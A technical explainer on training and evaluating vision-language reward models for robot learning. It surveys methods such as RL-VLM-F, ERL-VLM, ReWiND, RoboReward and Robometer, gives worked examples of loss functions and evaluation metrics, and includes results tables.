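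The method needs the complete video and several calls to a large model. Scoring one attempt took an average of 24 to 58 seconds across four Gemini models, so the reward arrives well after the episode ends.

There is also little evidence yet on tasks defined by order. The team's benchmark includes an event that the last frame does not show and a path that the robot must follow without crashing, but none of its 14 instructions specifies a sequence of steps. D&A keeps the frames in order and describes each one, so in principle it could tell "triangle, then circle" from the reverse. ViSTa's permutation problems would be an obvious way to test this.

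## Training a reward model on comparisons, ratings and robot failures

Large VLMs are too slow and expensive to score every step of a robot's training. One solution is to have the large model judge a sample of the images or attempts, then train a small network to predict its judgements. Another is to fine-tune a medium-sized VLM on robot video, so that one reward model can serve many tasks and robots. Both approaches depend on good labels, which are hardest to get for failed attempts.

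### Comparing two images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, had a VLM compare images from the agent's own practice. The policy and the reward network both start out random, and training repeats these steps:

1. The policy practises with rewards from the current network, and the program stores the camera images.
2. The program draws random pairs of images and sends each pair to the VLM with the task sentence. The VLM first describes how well each image achieves the goal. A second prompt then asks it to answer 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it sees no difference.
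3. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and trains the reward network on the rest.
4. The updated network rescores all the stored experience, and the policy continues learning from it.

The network gives each image a score r. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that image B beats image A:

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The training loss is −log of the probability that the network gives to the VLM's choice.

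Suppose image A shows the robot holding the orange beside the bowl, and image B shows the orange inside it. The untrained network scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, so its predicted probability that B is better is 1.105/(1.649 + 1.105) = 0.40. The VLM labels B as better, which makes the loss −ln 0.40 = 0.91. The gradient pushes B's score up and A's score down, each in proportion to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If a training step moves both scores by 0.60, B rises to 0.70 and A falls to −0.10, which raises the probability to 0.69 and lowers the loss to 0.37. In practice the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar images move too.

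The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither, so the comparisons do not determine where zero lies, which matters when episodes end on success.

The size of the difference between the two reward scores also reflects how consistent the VLM's answers are, and has little to do with distance from the goal. If the VLM prefers B in 80% of pairs like this one, the loss is lowest at a difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it always prefers B, the loss keeps falling as B's score rises further above A's.

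The team tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with five runs each. Agents trained with rewards based on similarity scores from CLIP, or the similar model BLIP-2, solved only CartPole. On every task, asking the same generative VLM for a score from 0 to 1 also worked less well than asking it for comparisons. For opening a drawer, most of its scores were 0, and the network trained on them learned to always predict 0.

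As a control, the team trained agents on comparisons that came from the simulator's own reward function. RL-VLM-F did at least as well on six tasks and worse on folding a cloth. It did better than the control at sweeping a cube into a hole, probably because the simulator's reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

Several simplifications helped the VLM. In the three robot-arm tasks, the team made the robot transparent so that the images showed only the object. This avoids an error seen with embedding models, which can reward the gripper's position even when the door stays closed. With a real camera, software would have to remove the robot from the images. The policies also received the simulator's state, and only the reward network used images.

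The VLM gave more correct than incorrect answers on every task, but its errors and undecided answers became more common as the difference in progress between the two images shrank. The learned reward was noisy, with many small peaks, yet on two of the three robot-arm tasks it was still highest where an expert's attempt had made the most progress.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on such comparisons, without a reward network.

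### Rating one attempt at a time

Early in training almost every attempt is bad, so comparing two of them teaches the reward model very little. The VLM may report no difference, which wastes the query, or report a difference that doesn't exist. A rating is still informative at this stage because it labels the attempt as bad.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced ERL-VLM in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate one stretch of behaviour at a time, for example as bad, average or good. A single image was enough for simple tasks. For more complicated instructions, the VLM received several images and, where useful, the actions between them.

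To learn from these ratings, the program adds up the network's rewards over each stretch and rescales the totals in a training batch to run from 0 to 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on divide that range into rating classes. The probability of class i is proportional to

exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

where R is the rescaled total. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. With boundaries at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, a stretch with R = 0.7 gets probabilities of 30% for bad, 36% for average and 34% for good.

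The program chooses the boundaries so that the number of stretches in each class matches the number of ratings. This fails when a batch contains only "bad" ratings, and the network then tends to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues included every type of rating in each batch and gave rare ratings more weight in the loss.

The VLM's ratings are also sometimes wrong. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the VLM's rating. Its slope with respect to P has size 1/P, so it is two and a half times as steep for a rating with a probability of 20% as for one with 50%. This gives more weight to unlikely ratings, some of which are mistakes. The team instead used the mean absolute error, which here equals 2(1 − P). Its slope always has size 2, so unlikely ratings get no extra weight.

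This change helped more than any other in the team's tests on three Meta-World tasks. Label smoothing, a common remedy that assumes a fixed share of the labels are wrong, did not help in the one task where the team tried it.

Agents did worse when the VLM used four rating classes than when it used two or three, probably because its ratings became less consistent. Two classes worked best for sweeping an object into a hole, which either succeeds or fails, while three worked best for a drawer task, where the drawer can be partly open.

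The main comparison covered the three Meta-World tasks and four types of household task in ALFRED, a simulator in which agents follow written instructions. ERL-VLM did best on six of the seven. RL-VLM-F matched it at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in ALFRED. Both methods used the same number of queries, and each comparison involves two trajectories, so RL-VLM-F had no fewer trajectories evaluated by the VLM. But it had only 75 comparisons per task in ALFRED, and more might narrow the gap.

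On a real robot, the team applied ratings to 50 recorded demonstrations per task and trained policies from the recordings alone. The policy trained with ratings opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% using a sparse reward and 23% using plain imitation.

### Why successful demonstrations are not enough

RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM learn from the agent's own attempts, many of which fail, but they need new labels for each new set of tasks. To work on unfamiliar tasks without new labels, a reward model needs much broader training data. Large public datasets could provide it, but they consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

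If every training video shows a success, a reward model can predict its labels well without learning what success looks like. When frame t of a T-frame video is labeled with progress t/T, a model that only estimates how much time has passed will be nearly right on every video. If the label is a final grade and every demonstration gets the top grade, a model that always predicts it has no error. Either model will then give high rewards to a policy's failed attempts during training.

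*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, reversing the video just after the grasp makes the robot appear to drop the cup. For example, if a ten-frame video is reversed at frame 6 for three frames, the model receives frames 1 to 6, then 5, 4 and 3, and learns that progress rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3.

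Some reversed videos are physically impossible. The team argues that they do little harm because the robot will never produce them. The model also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress is always zero.

ReWiND's reward model is a small network on top of fixed image and sentence encoders. In a Meta-World test, ReWiND trained this network on five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks plus a large set of other robot videos. It then checked whether the model correctly ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new tasks, made by agents at various stages of training.

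| Version | Correlation with time, training videos | Correlation with time, new tasks | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without reworded instructions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| With position information for every frame | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The model without rewinding looked perfect on the training videos, and its weakness was clearest when it ranked the agents' attempts. Adding position information to every frame improved the scores on successful videos of new tasks but also made the ranking worse, probably because the model learned to increase its output with the frame number. The full model therefore marks the position of only the first frame.

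Policies trained on these rewards reached a typical success rate of 79% on eight new Meta-World tasks, about twice the rate with the next-best reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. In these real-robot runs, a person signalled success, which gave the policy a bonus and ended the attempt, so the learned reward did not have to recognise success by itself. The reward did not help policies that confidently did the wrong task.

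Rewinding creates only failures that look like a success in reverse. It cannot show a robot picking up the wrong object or knocking over the right one. Changing the instruction can produce wrong-object failures, since a perfect video of a robot moving a banana is a failed attempt at moving an orange. Failures are easy to spot when the new instruction is unrelated to the video, so training also requires instructions that the video nearly satisfies. Cutting the video short also makes partial successes.

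### RoboReward: grades from 1 to 5

Lee and colleagues used both changed instructions and shortened videos to build the RoboReward dataset, which they released in January 2026. Their grades describe the end of an attempt:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change towards the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
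| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. The team took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of OXE's component datasets and gave them all a score of 5. The team also added RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations on one type of robot, where people had scored both successes and failures.

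The team made failure examples from the OXE videos by pairing them with new instructions. A VLM described each video in detail, and a language model then wrote instructions that the video satisfied only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot handled the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. The team also cut successful videos at early, middle and late points. Finally, a VLM removed examples whose grade did not match the video.

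This produced 45,072 training examples. Another 2,831 examples, which had different task descriptions and were each checked by people, became the benchmark, RoboRewardBench. The team fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the training examples.

In the team's simulator tests, policies did worse with a learned success-or-failure label than with progress grades. The cause was the model's errors in predicting the label, not the label's having only two values, since the simulator's true success-or-failure reward worked very well. A wrong success label changes the reward by its full range, while an error of one grade changes it by a quarter of the range.

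Lee and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. They measured the errors of the original VLM and of reward models from different stages of training on held-out attempts, then used each model to train policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83. This is strong, but it comes from versions of one VLM on three tasks, so accuracy may not predict success as well for reward models that are built differently.

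The benchmark results below are mean absolute errors, in grades:

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part | OXE part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.036 |
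| RoboReward 4B, trained without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 | – |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without any made failures | 1.450 | 0.797 | – |

Without the constructed failures, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The same VLM had an error of 1.032 before fine-tuning, so training on only OXE's successes and RoboArena made it worse, at least on the full benchmark. The training data contained no OXE videos graded below 5, so the model may have learned to give every OXE video a 5.

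On the RoboArena part, however, leaving out the artificial failures did no harm (0.797 against 0.806). This is the only part where the failures come from a policy's own attempts. All the failures in the OXE part came from the process that also produced the training data, so models trained on that data have an advantage there. Fine-tuning the 8B model reduced its error by 0.234 on the OXE part but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The overall score hides this difference because it averages over many small datasets, so RoboArena accounts for only about a twentieth of the score despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 examples.

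Lee and colleagues explain the result differently. RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and they argue that artificial failures are needed to cover the variety of robots and scenes elsewhere. Both explanations may be right. An experiment with natural failures from many types of robot would distinguish between them.

The real-robot test is more direct evidence that the model is useful. A robot arm practised two tasks for 6,000 steps each, starting from a policy trained on demonstrations and receiving one reward at the end of each attempt:

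| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the first task, the gap between RoboReward and the person, 10 successes against 15, could be due to chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini, 10 against 2, is less likely to be.

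Later models have beaten RoboReward's benchmark score. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reported an error of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for its own Flora-Rewarder, a larger VLM fine-tuned on several kinds of reward labels. Describe and Assess, the zero-shot method of Memmel and colleagues, also did better than RoboReward when it used GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are approximate because the set-up can matter as much as the model. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) measured an error of 1.11 for RoboReward 8B and 0.72 for the same model with a continuous score.

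### Robometer: adding comparisons to progress

A failed attempt is hard to grade frame by frame, because the robot may get halfway, drop the object, recover and drop it again. But it is easy to rank that attempt below a successful one at the same task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model on failures that nobody had scored.

Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that takes two videos of eight frames each. Giving both the same number of frames prevents the model from judging attempts by their length. It has three outputs, each with its own loss, and training minimises the sum:

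loss = progress loss + success loss + comparison loss

- For progress, the correct value at frame t of a successful demonstration is t/T. The model spreads its probability over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and its score is the average of their midpoints, weighted by probability.
- For success, the correct answer is "no" at every frame except the last. Successes are rare under this rule, so they get extra weight.
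- For the comparison, the model predicts which of the two videos does the task better.

The model scores each frame using only that frame and earlier ones, so it can provide rewards while the robot is still moving. The comparison uses both videos in full. A failed attempt without a score contributes only to the comparison loss.

The pairs come from three sources. Some show attempts of different quality at the same task. Others show two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, and the model learns to assign zero progress to the video that doesn't match. The rest pair a successful video with a partly reversed version of itself.

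Robometer does not use the Bradley-Terry formula, where the comparison directly trains the two scores. A separate output makes the comparison, so it can affect the progress scores only through the parts of the network that the outputs share. The effect was nevertheless large on new robots and scenes:

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Score gap between successes and failures |
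|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Value-order correlation, measured on successful attempts, hardly changed, but Kendall's tau doubled. More than two thirds of that gain came from comparing different tasks and reversed videos, before the training data included any failed attempts.

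RoboReward 4B had a tau of 0.50 on the same test. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its training method explains only part of its lead. The rest came from its own dataset of a million trajectories. The pretrained VLM was also essential, since a ReWiND-style network with 500 million parameters scored 0.01.

The team then used each model to improve a real robot's policy, which initially succeeded in 20% of trials. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. In a two-stage task, the results were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

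RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which also trains one model on both scores and comparisons, shows a similar case in which RoboReward 4B and 8B gave a 4 and a 5 to an outcome that deserved a 1. But the comparison with Robometer put RoboReward at somewhat of a disadvantage, because RoboReward was designed to grade finished attempts and here it also had to provide rewards during the attempt and decide when to stop.

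Robometer has trouble with long tasks because it receives only eight frames, which may leave out an important event. It also cannot detect a weak grip until the object slips, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues expect it to miss rare kinds of failure that its training data do not cover.

### Checking steps instead of estimating progress

A single progress score has to put very different events on one scale. Is a robot that has grasped the orange 30% done, or 50%? Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, avoid the question by keeping a record of which step the robot is on. Their system, from November 2026, uses two VLMs:

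1. Before training, GPT-5.5 divides the task into steps. For each step it writes a small reward program and a description of what completion looks like.
2. During practice, only the current step's reward program is active. For the orange, this might first reward moving closer to it, and later moving it closer to the bowl.
3. When a rule indicates that the step may be finished, Qwen3.5-9B compares the camera images with the description.
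4. If the model confirms completion, the robot gets a one-time bonus and the next step's reward program takes over. The policy also receives the new step number.

The record contains information that the latest image may lack, such as whether a robot that has returned to its starting position has already pressed the button.

The team tested the effect of the steps separately from that of the reward programs on a selection of simulated tasks. With the same programs, the average success rate was 68% when only one step's rewards were active at a time and 43% when all the steps' rewards were active at once. Hiding the step number from the policy reduced these rates to 47% and 40%, so the steps helped mainly when the policy received that number.

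The team also trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules checking the steps | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with the VLM checking the steps | 49.0% |
| One payment per completed subtask | 11.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

The team concludes that VLMs are better at checking steps than at estimating overall progress. The table is weak evidence for this, because RoboStep's reward programs read the simulator's state, such as the distance between gripper and object, while RoboReward and Robometer had only images. Rewarding completed subtasks without the programs gave 11.8%, not far above RoboReward, so most of RoboStep's advantage seems to come from the programs. A real robot would need another source for those measurements, so the team rebuilds the real scene in a simulator,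 trains there, and uses the VLM on the real robot only to track the current step.

The VLM was better than the rules at checking tasks with cloth, rope and liquids. It scored 38.3% on SoftGym, a set of such tasks, compared with 31.2% for the rules. A folded cloth is hard to define by the positions of its points but often easy to recognize by sight.

RoboReward and Robometer had both substantially improved real-robot policies that already succeeded some of the time. Here the policies started from scratch, and both rewards scored low and helped little. RoboReward did slightly better than Robometer, the reverse of the real-robot result.

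### Learning from a policy's own failures

Artificially created failures may differ from the mistakes that policies make. For *RoboFailAtlas*, also from November 2026, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on 85 simulated tasks and kept all 124,354 attempts, of which 85,969 failed. The policy produced these failures itself, but none happened on a physical robot.

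The dataset also records what went wrong and when for 29,500 attempts on 50 tasks. The labels cover each failure's type (such as a lost grip), its outcome (the part of the task left undone) and whether the robot recovered. Gemini proposed the labels, and people checked and corrected a portion. Gemini's labels agreed with the human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between people.

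Progress in this dataset can go down. A task has P phases, and the score averages the share of steps completed in each:

A = (1/P) × Σ (valid steps completed in the phase / steps in the phase)

Suppose the first phase is to reach and grasp the orange, and the second is to carry it to the bowl and release it. A robot that has done everything except release the orange scores (2/2 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. If it then moves back toward the table's edge and drops the orange, only the reaching step may still count, and the score falls to (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25, whereas a label based on elapsed time would keep rising.

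The team fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to predict progress, success and the failure labels from up to eight frames. The reward after each short series of actions is

r = change in progress + success score at the end − failure penalties

Because the reward depends on changes in progress, hovering earns nothing, provided that the predictions stay steady.

On test attempts, the new model's progress estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 for RoboReward 4B and 0.341 for Robometer. But only the new model had trained on other attempts at the same 50 tasks, by the same policy in the same simulator, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of relevant training data.

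The policy results reveal more about the failure labels. Zhao and colleagues trained policies on five tasks and tested each in 100 scenes per task:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

The model trained only on progress and success predicted progress more accurately, with an error of 0.086 compared with 0.096, but its policies did much worse. Lee and colleagues' correlation between accuracy and policy success therefore does not always hold, because a slightly less accurate model can produce better policies if its reward also penalises specific mistakes.

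Failure penalties helped on all five tasks. Compared with the simulator's success signal, they added 24 percentage points for adjusting a bottle and 15 for pressing a stapler. Gains on the other three tasks averaged only about 3 points.

The variety of training tasks also affected accuracy. A model trained on 4,739 attempts from ten tasks had a progress error of 0.176 across all 50 tasks. Spreading the same number of attempts over all 50 reduced this to 0.126, but the error on the original ten rose from 0.120 to 0.139 because the model saw fewer examples of each. With five times as many attempts spread over the 50 tasks, the error on the original ten fell to 0.109.

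## Testing a reward model before using it

Developers can test a reward model on recorded attempts before training a policy with it. The test takes little effort because the robot doesn't have to move, and it can rule out a poor model. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate versions of one VLM generally led to better policies. But a good test result doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a policy in training will do things that the recordings don't contain.

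A thorough test goes through these steps:

1. Collect successes, near misses and failures of the same task, and have a person label them.
2. Score every attempt and check the scores within each video.
3. Compare the model's ranking of the attempts with the person's.
4. Score the videos against the instructions for other tasks.
5. Reword the instruction.
6. Change the camera, the room and the robot.

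### Collecting the attempts

Near misses are especially useful test cases because a half-trained policy produces many of them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives as examples a peg that stops just short of its hole, a gripper that looks closed but never touches the object, and a part that the robot releases slightly too early. Staged failures are easier to get, but the staging may leave visible traces, and a model can do well just by recognising them.

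The attempts should also start from similar positions, so that the model can't rank them by differences in the scene. In RoboArena, which supplied part of RoboReward's training data, several policies attempt the same task on the same robot from similar starting positions. A person scores each attempt from 0 to 100, then says which of two attempts was better and why.

Some videos don't show enough for anyone to label them. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) had one person label 200 public robot videos, and the outcome of 65 was unclear. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures but kept them in the released data. They are worth keeping because a model that scores them confidently is probably guessing.

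Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model rejects 18 of 20 failures, its true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### Separating goal frames from other frames

A frame score can be tested on single images that a person has labelled as showing the goal or not. Rocamonde and colleagues did this for their humanoid and measured the agreement by *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The general definition first removes certain differences between two rewards that don't affect which policy is best. When both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, this amounts to subtracting each reward's average, and the distance becomes

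D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the labels, which are 1 for goal frames and 0 for others. D is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 if the scores are unrelated to the labels, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

Suppose two goal frames score 0.31 and 0.29, and two other frames score 0.28 and 0.24. The goal frames score 0.04 higher on average, and the four scores give ρ = 0.78 and D = 0.33. If the scores varied more within each group but the averages stayed the same, ρ would be lower and D higher. A high D can therefore reveal that scores depend more on irrelevant details than on the goal.

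EPIC distance only reveals mistakes that the model makes on the test images. If every non-goal image shows the humanoid lying on the floor, a model that confuses kneeling with sitting can still get a low distance. EPIC distance also ignores any constant added to all the scores, although this can change what the agent learns when episodes end on success. There is also no known distance below which a model is good enough, as the sudden success of the kneeling agents showed.

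### Following progress through a video

Suppose a robot carries an orange halfway to a bowl, drops it, and continues to the bowl with an empty gripper. A reward model scores five frames of this failed attempt:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| True progress | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model's scores rise with every frame, so their value-order correlation is a perfect 1, but the final score is off by 0.8. The true values have a correlation of −0.22, because the robot loses its progress after the third frame.

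Value-order correlation identifies models whose scores fluctuate during a successful attempt. It doesn't show whether a model can detect failure, and a high correlation on a failed video may be a bad sign. OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* ranks VLMs by this measure on two hidden test sets that contain only completed attempts, so a high rank is not evidence that a model can detect failures. Correlations from different papers may not be comparable, because some teams correlate ranks, while Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues evaluated Robometer with Pearson correlation, which also falls when scores rise unevenly.

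Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the model's scores and the true ones. In the example, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the MAE is 0.28. MAE detects scores that rise in the right order but at the wrong level, but it can hide a serious mistake at the end of a long video. If a model is right for 95 frames and wrong by 0.8 for the last five, its MAE is only 0.04. If the reward depends on the final score, the final error should be reported separately.

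### Errors and recoveries

MAE requires a true progress value for every frame, which is hard to define when the robot makes a mistake. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark called ReSTEP, which contains 3,156 attempts by a two-armed robot at handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each attempt and the frames where something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

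The team turns these marks into a reference score. Progress rises in a straight line within each stage. During an error lasting L frames, it falls on each frame by

β = min(α, v/L)

where α is the rate at which it was rising and v is its value just before the error. Afterwards it rises again, at whatever rate brings it to the planned value by the end of the stage.

Suppose progress has reached 0.40, rising by 0.002 per frame, when the robot makes an error lasting 50 frames. β is the smaller of 0.002 and 0.008, so progress falls by 0.002 per frame to 0.30. If the stage should end at 0.50 and 100 frames remain, progress then rises by 0.002 per frame. Under this rule, the amount of progress lost depends on how long the error lasts. A robot that drops a bottle within ten frames loses only 0.02, even if it has to start the stage again. A low MAE on ReSTEP means that a model's predictions closely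 match this rule, which may differ from a person's judgment of how much progress was lost.

Wang, Niu and colleagues also replaced value-order correlation with the rank correlation between predicted and reference progress. In the orange example, the true values would have a rank correlation of 1, and the steadily rising scores would have one of −0.22.

Their own model, REMORA, keeps a small visual memory for each camera and updates it with every frame. It predicts probabilities for 201 progress values instead of a single number. If two stages look alike, the probabilities may peak at both 0.2 and 0.8, and the average, 0.5, would match neither stage. REMORA uses the peak closest to its previous estimate, so if that was 0.25, the new estimate is 0.2.

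The bottle task is the better test, since 25 of its 120 test attempts contain errors. The team compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier progress model trained on the same reference scores:

| Model | MAE | Rank correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median instead of a peak | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA's scores were slightly closer to the reference, while SARM ordered the frames better. REMORA's clearest advantage was its steadier progress curve, whose slope changed only about a third as much from frame to frame as SARM's. That is useful when the reward is the change in progress, because any jitter in the curve then becomes jitter in the reward.

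The parcel results provide little evidence about setbacks, since only one of 196 test attempts contains a marked error, but they help explain the value of memory. A version given the current view and the three before it had an MAE of 0.0149. Spreading four views over three seconds reduced this to 0.0114, and the version with recurrent memory had an MAE of 0.0110, so most of the improvement came from looking further back.

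Every attempt in ReSTEP ends in success. The dataset can test whether a model notices a setback, but someone choosing a reward model also needs to test it on attempts that never recover.

### Ranking whole attempts

Kendall's tau tests whether better attempts get higher scores:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If a reward model scores a success 0.8, a near miss 0.9 and a clear failure 0.2, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. In the version that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use, a tie counts as neither right nor wrong, so a model that gives every attempt 0.9 has a τ of 0.

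Tau can contradict value-order correlation. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer and the original Qwen3-VL 4B on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections:

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Score gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, before this fine-tuning | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
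| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.302 |

Judged by value-order correlation, the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL looks better than the original Robometer, yet it barely separates successes from failures.

The gap between scores is also worth reporting, because tau depends only on their order. Scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 for a success, a near miss and a failure give a perfect tau, but a success threshold would have to fall between 0.94 and 0.95.

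The team also used three versions of Robometer on two simulated tasks to check whether better scores on these measures led to faster learning. Agents learned fastest with the version that had both the highest tau (0.92) and the highest value-order correlation (0.98), so the experiment can't show which measure better predicts learning speed.

*Pairwise preference accuracy* is closely related to tau. Tian and colleagues take all pairs of attempts at the same task to which a person gave different scores, and count how often the model prefers the same attempt:

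A = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order / all such pairs)

Without ties, τ = 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a τ of 0.5, and random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a τ of 0.

### Three reward models against human rankings

Tian and colleagues used this measure to compare three kinds of reward model with RoboArena's human scores. They trained ReWiND on successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, ran GVL with GPT-5, and used Robo-Dopamine, a VLM already fine-tuned to predict progress.

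| Type of task | Pairwise accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Turning objects to a new position, pouring | low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

On tool use, some of the models did barely better than chance. Attempts at the easier tasks often end in visibly different outcomes, such as the wrong object in the gripper. With tools, one attempt may be better because the robot avoids a dangerous contact or doesn't drop the tool, and a model that tracks general progress can miss this.

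The team's videos show how such errors arise. In one, a robot pouring nuts from a red cup onto a plate spilled some beside the plate, but GVL and ReWiND kept raising their rewards, as with the lid that hit the bowl. This mistake would not lower their value-order correlation, because the robot keeps moving towards the end of the task.

Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts by the sum of the rewards over each video. Summing can favour long videos, so it may explain some of the disagreement with people. Comparing the final scores as well would separate this effect from disagreement caused by the rewards themselves.

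### Showing the model real failures

The team then tried to improve GVL by adding examples of failure to its prompt, without retraining the VLM. They tested three kinds of example:

- **Descriptions.** A language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into common failures, such as grasping the right object but never releasing it. These did little to improve accuracy.
- **Descriptions with video.** Adding frames from real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, but did not help with tool use.
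- **Descriptions, video and rewards for each frame.** This raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

RoboArena has no rewards for individual frames, so the team generated them by having GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the person's preference, then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. When a robot dropped a wiper in one video, GVL lowered its reward sharply only if it had been given such an example.

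The examples came from the same tasks as the test. The results are therefore good evidence that rated failures of a task help a model judge other attempts at that task, but weaker evidence that they would help with a new task.

One objection is that the models lack information, such as touch and force, rather than examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without such signals. That is reasonable for a visible spill or collision, but the 65 unclear videos in Chen's sample show that people can't always judge from video either.

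### Swapping the instructions

A model can rank attempts at one task correctly while hardly using the instruction. To check this, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues take successful videos of several tasks and score each one against every instruction. An invented example for three tasks might look like this:

| Video | "Put the orange in the bowl" | "Put the banana in the bowl" | "Close the drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|
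| Orange goes into bowl | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Banana goes into bowl | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Drawer closes | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.8** |

The bold scores are for matching pairs and should be the highest in their columns, as they are here. Dividing each bold score by its column total and averaging the results summarises the matrix. The three shares are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.80, which average 0.62. A model that gave every pair the same score would get 0.33.

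The individual cells are often more informative than the average. Here the model easily distinguishes the drawer from the fruit, but it gives a banana 0.7 when the instruction asks for an orange. A robot trained on this reward could earn most of it with the wrong fruit. The test is hardest, and most useful, when the instructions fit the same scene and differ in only one object or action. Because every video shows a success at some task, the matrix doesn't show how the model scores near misses.

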